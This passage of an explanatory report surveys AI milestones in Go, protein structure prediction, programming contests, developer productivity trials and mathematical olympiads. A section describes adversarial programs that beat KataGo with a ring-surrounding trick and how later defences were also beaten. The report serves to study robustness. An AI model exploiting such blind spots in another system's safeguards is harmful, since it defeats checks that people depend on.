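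That testimony is stronger evidence than the timing alone, but a Chinese government plan for combining the internet with industry had already named AI as one of its priorities in July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any professional. The match probably made AI more urgent for officials who were already interested in it.

Private investment is even harder to attribute to AlphaGo. Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders had announced it in December 2015. Investors in 2016 could also consider the ImageNet results and their commercial uses.

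### How Go changed

Professional Go players now train with programs that use AlphaZero's methods. In *8 years later*, an article on Google's blog, Lee (2024) wrote that students can learn far more by studying games AI has played. He also said that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match, though he gave no figures. Lee retired in 2019, and said that even the best human player could no longer be the best Go player.

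In *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* (2023), Willingham describes players rethinking their moves, and there is good evidence that they also play better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using a modern Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than the new moves tried before AlphaGo. Because a program judged the moves, simply copying programs would have raised players' scores, but copying them well is still a real improvement, since programs now beat every professional in even games.

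A match in July 2026 gave a rough measure of the remaining gap. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the free program KataGo two games to one, with a head start of two stones in each game. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, put this advantage at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin won the last game by avoiding fights and protecting his early lead, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 观察者网.

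PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* left the extra stones out of its headline and called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. The Korean reporter 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully called him the first professional to do so in an official game. An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had beaten KataGo without extra stones more than three years earlier.

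### Strategies that beat superhuman programs

Pelrine used a method that another program had discovered. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo played at a superhuman level. It lets KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Pelrine learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

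The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it easily. Elo ratings can't represent this, because a single number works only if the players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones. A player who wins 97% of games should be rated about 600 points above the opponent, so the attacker would rank far above KataGo, which beats every human champion in normal play.

The weakness probably comes from self-play, because a program that practises against copies of itself rarely meets a plan that none of the copies would try. Tesauro warned of this problem in the 1990s. The same attack worked on other programs that followed AlphaZero's design, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

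Lee and Ke were excellent players trying to play good Go, so their games did not test how AlphaGo would do against someone looking only for its mistakes. The missing test hardly matters for compressing videos, since nobody is trying to make the program fail, but it would matter for a system that guards a computer network.

KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the trick, which helped against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others, one of which replaced the convolutional network with a different design. They then trained new attackers, which beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

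## AlphaFold and the protein structure competition

For about fifty years, biologists had wanted computers to predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold programs won a competition in this task in 2018 and 2020. The programs share few methods with AlphaGo, but scientists could use the predictions almost immediately.

### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply work out the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), less than 0.1% of known proteins have a measured shape.

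A computer can't try every possible shape. By one estimate, a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Testing 10^13 a second would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has taken place every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not yet published. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, contestants receive only the amino acid sequences and typically have three weeks to return their predictions. Some of the proteins have relatives with known shapes, which can serve as templates, but the hardest have no such relatives that can be detected. CASP's proteins are harder to predict, on average, than a newly measured protein picked at random, whereas most contests are easier than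 the job they imitate.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible, then average the percentages of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) A largely random model scores about 20, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, and CASP's assessors had long treated a model scoring 90 as being as accurate as an experiment.

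| Contest | Winner's average GDT score |
|---|---|
| Up to 2016 | Rarely above 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | Nearly 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | Nearly 90 |

Hill and Stein describe these scores as averages for all targets, but they are probably for the hardest ones, since programs already scored much higher than 40 when they had a good template.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best team's typical error was 2.8 Å. AlphaFold 2 also remained fairly accurate outside the contest, with a typical error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories made public after DeepMind collected its training data.

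### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. In an invented example, the 12th amino acid has a positive charge and the 80th a negative one in humans and mice, while the charges are reversed in frogs and yeast. If only one had changed, the two would have repelled each other and might have spoiled the shape. The pattern suggests that they sit close together, although 67 other amino acids separate them along the chain.

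*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that keeps its information in two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and represents how the two lie relative to each other. In each of its 48 blocks of calculations, the network uses each table to update the other.

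Much of this updating uses attention, which language models also use. To update an entry, the network takes a weighted average of other entries, giving the most weight to those it scores as most relevant. Real entries are lists of numbers, but if three entries were the single numbers 10, 20 and 40, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result would be 15. Other updates involve three positions at a time, because the distances between them have to be possible in space. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart.

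The last part, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. It can temporarily break the chain, which lets it correct one part without disturbing the rest. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. The network also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, so users have some idea which parts to trust.

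AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which laboratories have deposited measured structures since the 1970s. DeepMind also had a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 other protein sequences, then trained a new network on a mixture of measured structures and the most confident predictions. Both the training data and the competition depended on decades of laboratory work.

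### Predictions for nearly everyone

Biologists have a finite list of known proteins, so DeepMind could predict most of their structures in advance and give the predictions away, whereas a Go program has to work out its moves afresh in every game. In July 2021, eight months after the CASP result became public, DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later its database held more than 200 million.

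Hassabis writes that these are all the proteins known to science, which is slightly too broad because DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons and very long proteins because they needed too much computing. He also writes that more than 3 million researchers use the database, though that figure doesn't measure how much it has helped.

Rival databases have followed. In May 2026 the biomedical institute Biohub released 1.1 billion predicted structures. Sergey Ovchinnikov, a biologist at MIT, considers them a supplement to AlphaFold's database rather than a replacement (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

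### What changed in laboratories

Hill and Stein counted the structures that laboratories deposited in the archive up to early 2024 and found no decline, which suggests that predictions were not replacing experiments. Many researchers were using the predictions to help with their measurements. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers often interpret their data by starting from the known shape of a similar protein, and a prediction can supply that starting shape. Among proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, the share of structures solved from a starting shape rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half.

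In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that AlphaFold users submitted 45% to 49% more measured structures than other structural biologists matched on their earlier records, but published only 2.5% more papers. They identified users by their citations, and warn that productive researchers may have been more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, kept control of the methods and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) described the result as an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the figure covers all structures, and the study measured novelty separately.

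AlphaFold could have greatly increased its users' output of structures while the total stayed roughly flat. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) linked 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. Even if AlphaFold had raised that group's output by 47%, the total would be only about 7% higher than without it, which would be hard to see in the overall trend.

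Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has drawn laboratories towards unfamiliar proteins. Sun and colleagues found that the share of new structures from novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and that the decline stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. But Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that AlphaFold mainly encouraged more work on proteins that laboratories had already measured. They compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. High-confidence prediction of an entire protein raised the number of deposited structures by 41%, but did not increase the number of proteins measured for the first time.

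The two studies use different baselines. Sun and colleagues assume that the old decline would have continued, so they count a flat share as a gain. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted and badly predicted proteins in the same years. This makes their result less sensitive to other changes around 2021, such as the pandemic, but they would miss any effect AlphaFold had on both groups. Such an effect can't explain the whole disagreement, because Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among well-predicted proteins.

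The evidence of an effect is stronger for other basic research, such as work on what proteins do in cells. Hill and Stein studied about 547,000 proteins. Those with a measured structure before July 2021 gained little from a prediction, so they served as the control group. By comparing growth in the number of papers on each group, Hill and Stein estimated that AlphaFold increased papers on the other proteins by 16% to 25%, depending on how they counted papers. The estimate reached 35% to 40% by 2024. The method assumes that, without AlphaFold, papers on both groups would have grown at the same rate, as they roughly had before.

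Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, helped the team guess that three sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and experiments then supported the idea.

### Which problem AlphaFold solved

After the 2020 contest, CASP's founder, John Moult, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved. Hassabis writes that DeepMind "finally cracked" it. Whether they are right depends on what the problem includes. Mohnen and Gans distinguish a protein's static shape from how it moves and how it combines with other molecules. AlphaFold 2 succeeded mostly at predicting the static shape.

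Many proteins change shape as they work, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold tends to predict only one dominant shape, according to ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), which describes a way to correct this with experimental data. In a review, Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) found that when a protein can fold in more than one way, predictions of the alternatives are often inaccurate or missing.

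A mutation that changes one amino acid can cause a disease, but it leaves the set of related sequences almost the same, so AlphaFold 2 may predict nearly the same shape with or without the mutation. A method called *MoDAFold* is designed to address this by adding a simulation of how the atoms move.

Even the static shape may not be accurate enough for some uses. Berkeley Lab reports that AlphaFold's most confident predictions have about twice the error of high-quality experimental structures. About 10% of these predictions have errors so large that the affected parts are useless for detailed work such as drug discovery. AlphaFold 2 also does not account for other molecules attached to the protein. These faults matter much less to a biologist comparing the overall shapes of proteins to study their evolution.

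The contest now puts more weight on the harder questions. At CASP17 in 2026, teams predicted how proteins combine with one another and with DNA or RNA, and estimated how accurate such models were. A Chinese team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). It is fair to call predicting the main shape of most single protein chains "solved", but this made just one expensive step in protein science cheap.

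### From a shape to a medicine

Andrei Lupas, one of the scientists who assessed the 2020 results, said of AlphaFold 2, "This will change medicine." Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists choose and improve candidates. But researchers must first show that the protein matters in a disease, and later test the drug in animals and people.

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. If measuring a protein's structure took, hypothetically, one year of a 12-year project, an instant prediction would save at most about 8% of the time. It would save nothing if a laboratory had already measured the structure or if other work could continue during the measurement. Laboratories reported the structure of the HIV drug saquinavir's target in 1989, and US regulators approved the drug six years later, in 1995, even though they were hurrying because of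 the AIDS epidemic.

Hill and Stein also found no increase, up to 2024, in early drug research on the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted. They measured this research by published tests of whether small molecules attach to particular proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Drug research may not have increased because biologists still know too little about what these proteins do. Research on their role in disease had risen sharply by 2024, so drug work may follow.

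Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021, within Google's parent company Alphabet, to design drugs with methods that build on AlphaFold. A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins combine with small molecules. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its own software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of such predictions. The software also estimates how tightly a molecule will attach to a protein, which chemists need to know before they decide what to make.

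Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion in three announced rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). When it announced the latest $5 billion in November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results, but its first drugs had not yet reached clinical trials. The company originally aimed to start trials by the end of 2025, then moved the goal to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

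Some other companies' AI-discovered drugs have already reached human trials. Bilodeau (2026) covers these trials in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* But "AI-discovered" can mean that software chose the protein to target, designed the molecule, or both. Even a successful trial would not by itself show that predicting protein structures was responsible for the drug's success.

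## Programming contests and everyday software work

A company can use a working program immediately, whereas a predicted protein shape is only one step towards a medicine. This gives some reason to expect that success in programming contests will predict what AI can do for software companies. Between 2022 and 2025, AI systems rose from average results in these contests to first place, but a randomised trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced developers slower.

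### From AlphaCode to the ICPC World Finals

A contest problem states exactly what a program must do with its input. Contestants write a short program from scratch, and a computer runs it on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated how DeepMind's AlphaCode would have ranked in ten contests on the website Codeforces. On average, 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode, though the figure ranged from 20.9% to 73.9% across the contests.

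*Programming Is Hard* (2022), a paper on teaching programming, quotes a higher estimate of AlphaCode's rank, in the top 28% of people who had entered a Codeforces contest in the previous six months. This estimate is probably higher because it counts each person once, while regular contestants, who tend to be stronger, make up more of the field in any one contest.

Secondary-school students compete individually in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours.

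| Contest | System | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Codeforces contests | AlphaCode | 54.3% of contestants did better, on average | Simulated entries with estimated time penalties |
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI's o1-ioi | 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal | Students' limits on time and submissions |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning models | Gold-medal score, behind only 5 of 330 students | Students' limits, no internet |
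| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems, enough for second place | Five hours |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning models | 12 of 12 problems (the best student team solved 11) | Five hours |

The 2024 result depended heavily on the submission limit. When OpenAI let o1-ioi make 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, its score rose from 213 points to 362, above the threshold for gold. In 2025 OpenAI's models reached gold under the same submission limit as the students.

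OpenAI did not train a model specifically for either 2025 contest. GPT-5, which customers could already use, solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems, and an experimental model solved the last. DeepMind had not released AlphaCode to the public, so its results were much further from direct use than OpenAI's.

### What a contest leaves out

Most paid programming starts with existing code. In one real task, a function for splitting text into sentences counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The fix may be short, but the developer has to find the right place for it in a large project, avoid breaking anything else and follow conventions that may be unwritten. Another developer then reviews the change, and someone has to maintain it for years, which isn't necessary for a contest entry.

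Early experiments on productivity used tasks closer to contest problems. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took 56% less time. But the server was very basic, the programmers could see the tests, and the model's training data probably included code for many similar servers.

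### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a more realistic test between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) involved 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

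The developers listed 246 pieces of real work, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, with equal probability, whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

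Becker and colleagues measured the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| | Change in time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
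| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers had therefore become slower with AI, though they believed they were faster. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, and were wrong only about the effect of AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so it barely excludes zero. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this difference to reach 19%.

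Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had. Contests don't involve a large existing project or years of unwritten knowledge about it, so contest scores could not have revealed those two problems.

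The trial does not show that AI slowed programmers in general. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well help people starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help even the experienced developers in the study.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both confidence intervals included zero.

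The researchers considered these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

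Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide a large effect. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 50% on the other three, for an average saving of 18.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%.

An outside reanalysis supports the idea that AI helped more with some tasks than others. TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks where the developer had forecast a large benefit from AI.

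In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Developers in that trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so these survey answers are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

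METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. All participants worked on the same task, making a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

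The pilot's result cannot be compared directly with the 19% slowdown, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI. The task also had a single measurable goal, so it was more like a contest problem than the work in the first trial was. METR's three experiments therefore do not form a trend, but they suggest that AI became much more useful to programmers after early 2025.

### When the tests pass but the maintainer says no

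SWE-bench Verified is a fixed benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a repair. The repair succeeds if the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and no other tests break.

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, may reject code that passes these tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate therefore got an adjusted score of 50%.

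Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests.

These models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so later models may do better. METR also thinks that better instructions could have fixed many of the faults.

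### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

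Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One passed only if the fix contained a function called "get_annotation", although a correct fix could use any name. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, so little room remained for real improvement. Epoch AI had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at only 5% to 10%, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark flawed.

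Models had also been trained on some of the answers, because the problems came from public code that companies use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI found that models from Anthropic and Google could also recall parts of the benchmark. Because faulty tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, a small rise no longer showed that a model had become better at programming.

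OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-bench Pro. When OpenAI later audited that too, it estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### How laboratories write code in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if each line of code is as good and as compact as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

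The gain in output is much smaller than the gain in code because researchers do other work too. Suppose coding takes 60 hours (an invented figure) of a 100-hour project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 40 + 60/8, or about 48 hours, so it is only about twice as fast.

Counting lines of code may also exaggerate the gain from AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines on tasks forecast to take the same time, but took longer to finish than without it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a newer study in which developers using AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

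Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

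Newer benchmarks have tried to measure what maintainers want. In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode, which is meant to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Experienced maintainers wrote the grading criteria. In October, Cognition released a harder version with stricter criteria and model solutions that change 89% more lines on average (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026).

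| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. A change gets zero if it fails an essential criterion and otherwise earns partial credit for the criteria it meets, so the score is not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

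The six models' scores had been within 8 points of one another, but on the harder version they spanned almost 22. SWE-2 also fell from third place to last, whereas the ranking of the ImageNet programs barely changed on new photographs. One likely reason is that Recht's team tried to reproduce the original ImageNet test, while Cognition chose larger and more varied work.

### Did the contests give early warning?

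Contest results showed the direction of change before it was obvious in everyday work. In the year to August 2025, OpenAI's systems rose from the 49th to the 98th percentile at the IOI. Six months later, METR reported that many developers were unwilling to work without AI. The 19% slowdown would have been a very poor forecast for 2026.

The contests were much worse at showing how useful AI already was. In early 2025 the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and experts expected them to save developers more than a third of their time. But METR's trial showed that they were slowing some developers down. The trial also helped explain why, which contest results could not have done.

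Watching models attempt real work gave the most useful warning. When METR published its trial, it already had preliminary evidence that an agent could often write the main part of a change but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the required style. AI developers could work on these faults. When maintainers later reviewed AI-written code for METR, most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality.

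Contest medals therefore deserved more weight as evidence than the trial alone would have suggested, but a company could not have used them to decide when to reorganise its work. AlphaCode reached an average level in programming contests three years before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed developers down. A better forecast would have combined the fast improvement in contests with repeated tests on real projects.

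### Productivity in the wider economy

Large gains in programming have not yet produced large gains across the economy. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in November that signs of higher productivity from AI were visible "if you squint", but "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman 2026). He estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending and do not show that AI has made workers more productive.

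Economists at the US Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion from evidence up to about June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity growth appeared small so far. Productivity had grown faster in recent years, but most of the increase began before generative AI spread. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The economists still expect large effects eventually.

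Others think the gains have already begun. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported the argument that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase". On this view, productivity follows a J-curve, falling at first while firms learn to use a new technology and rising later. Factories had a similar delay with electric motors. However, faster growth in a single year cannot show that AI was the cause.

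Furman described a similar split between firms to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 in July. He said some had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with AI, most had not used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% had made substantial gains. He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected annual growth in labour productivity to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hoped for.

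## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

AI systems reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, a gold-medal score in 2025 and full marks in 2026. People have to mark the answers by reading them, because each one is a proof in ordinary language, whereas a computer can mark a programming contest by running the entries. The 2025 result started an argument about whether a machine that could solve olympiad problems would soon be useful in mathematical research.

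### How the contest works

The IMO began in 1959 and is for students who have not started university. Each country enters up to six, who work alone with pen and paper. They have 4.5 hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Usually one is easy, one medium and one hard, though most school students could not solve even the easy ones. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements.

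Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Markers give partial credit sparingly, and a student who finds the right number without proving it gets at most one point. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and helped mark the 2024 and 2025 contests, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The markers, called coordinators, first try the problem themselves. Then, before they see any students' papers, they must draw up a scheme that sets the value of each kind of partial progress. After the exam, each team's leader argues for its students' marks.

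Medals depend on rank, with gold usually going to about the top 8%, so the cutoff varies from year to year. Gold required 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

### AlphaProof and the silver-medal score of 2024

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning and search methods of AlphaZero. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the system a year after its result. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which turned proving into something like a game, where the position is the list of statements still to prove and a move is a step in the proof.

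Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One possible move splits the problem into two statements, one for even n and one for odd n, and the program then has to prove both. Lean rejects any invalid step, and the program wins when no statements are left to prove.

AlphaZero could create its own practice games, but AlphaProof needed problems to practise on. According to Scientific American, DeepMind had its Gemini model translate a million problems into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and gradually learned which steps were useful. Even a mistranslated problem could serve as practice, because Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement.

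A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. It could solve 84% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 54% for its predecessor, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and their total of 28 points was one short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* explains that people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

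AlphaProof's most impressive success was solving Problem 6, which only five students solved. The problem gave a property of a function, and students were expected to work out more general facts about such functions and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given property again and again, in what Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. The organisers' guide contained seven solutions, none like AlphaProof's. Burnham suspected that this approach would not work for most interesting mathematics.

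### The gold-medal scores of 2025

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 points. Both models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. They solved the first five problems completely and received no points for the sixth.

Google used a version of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google trained it further on proofs and other multi-step reasoning, and gave it good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about the IMO.

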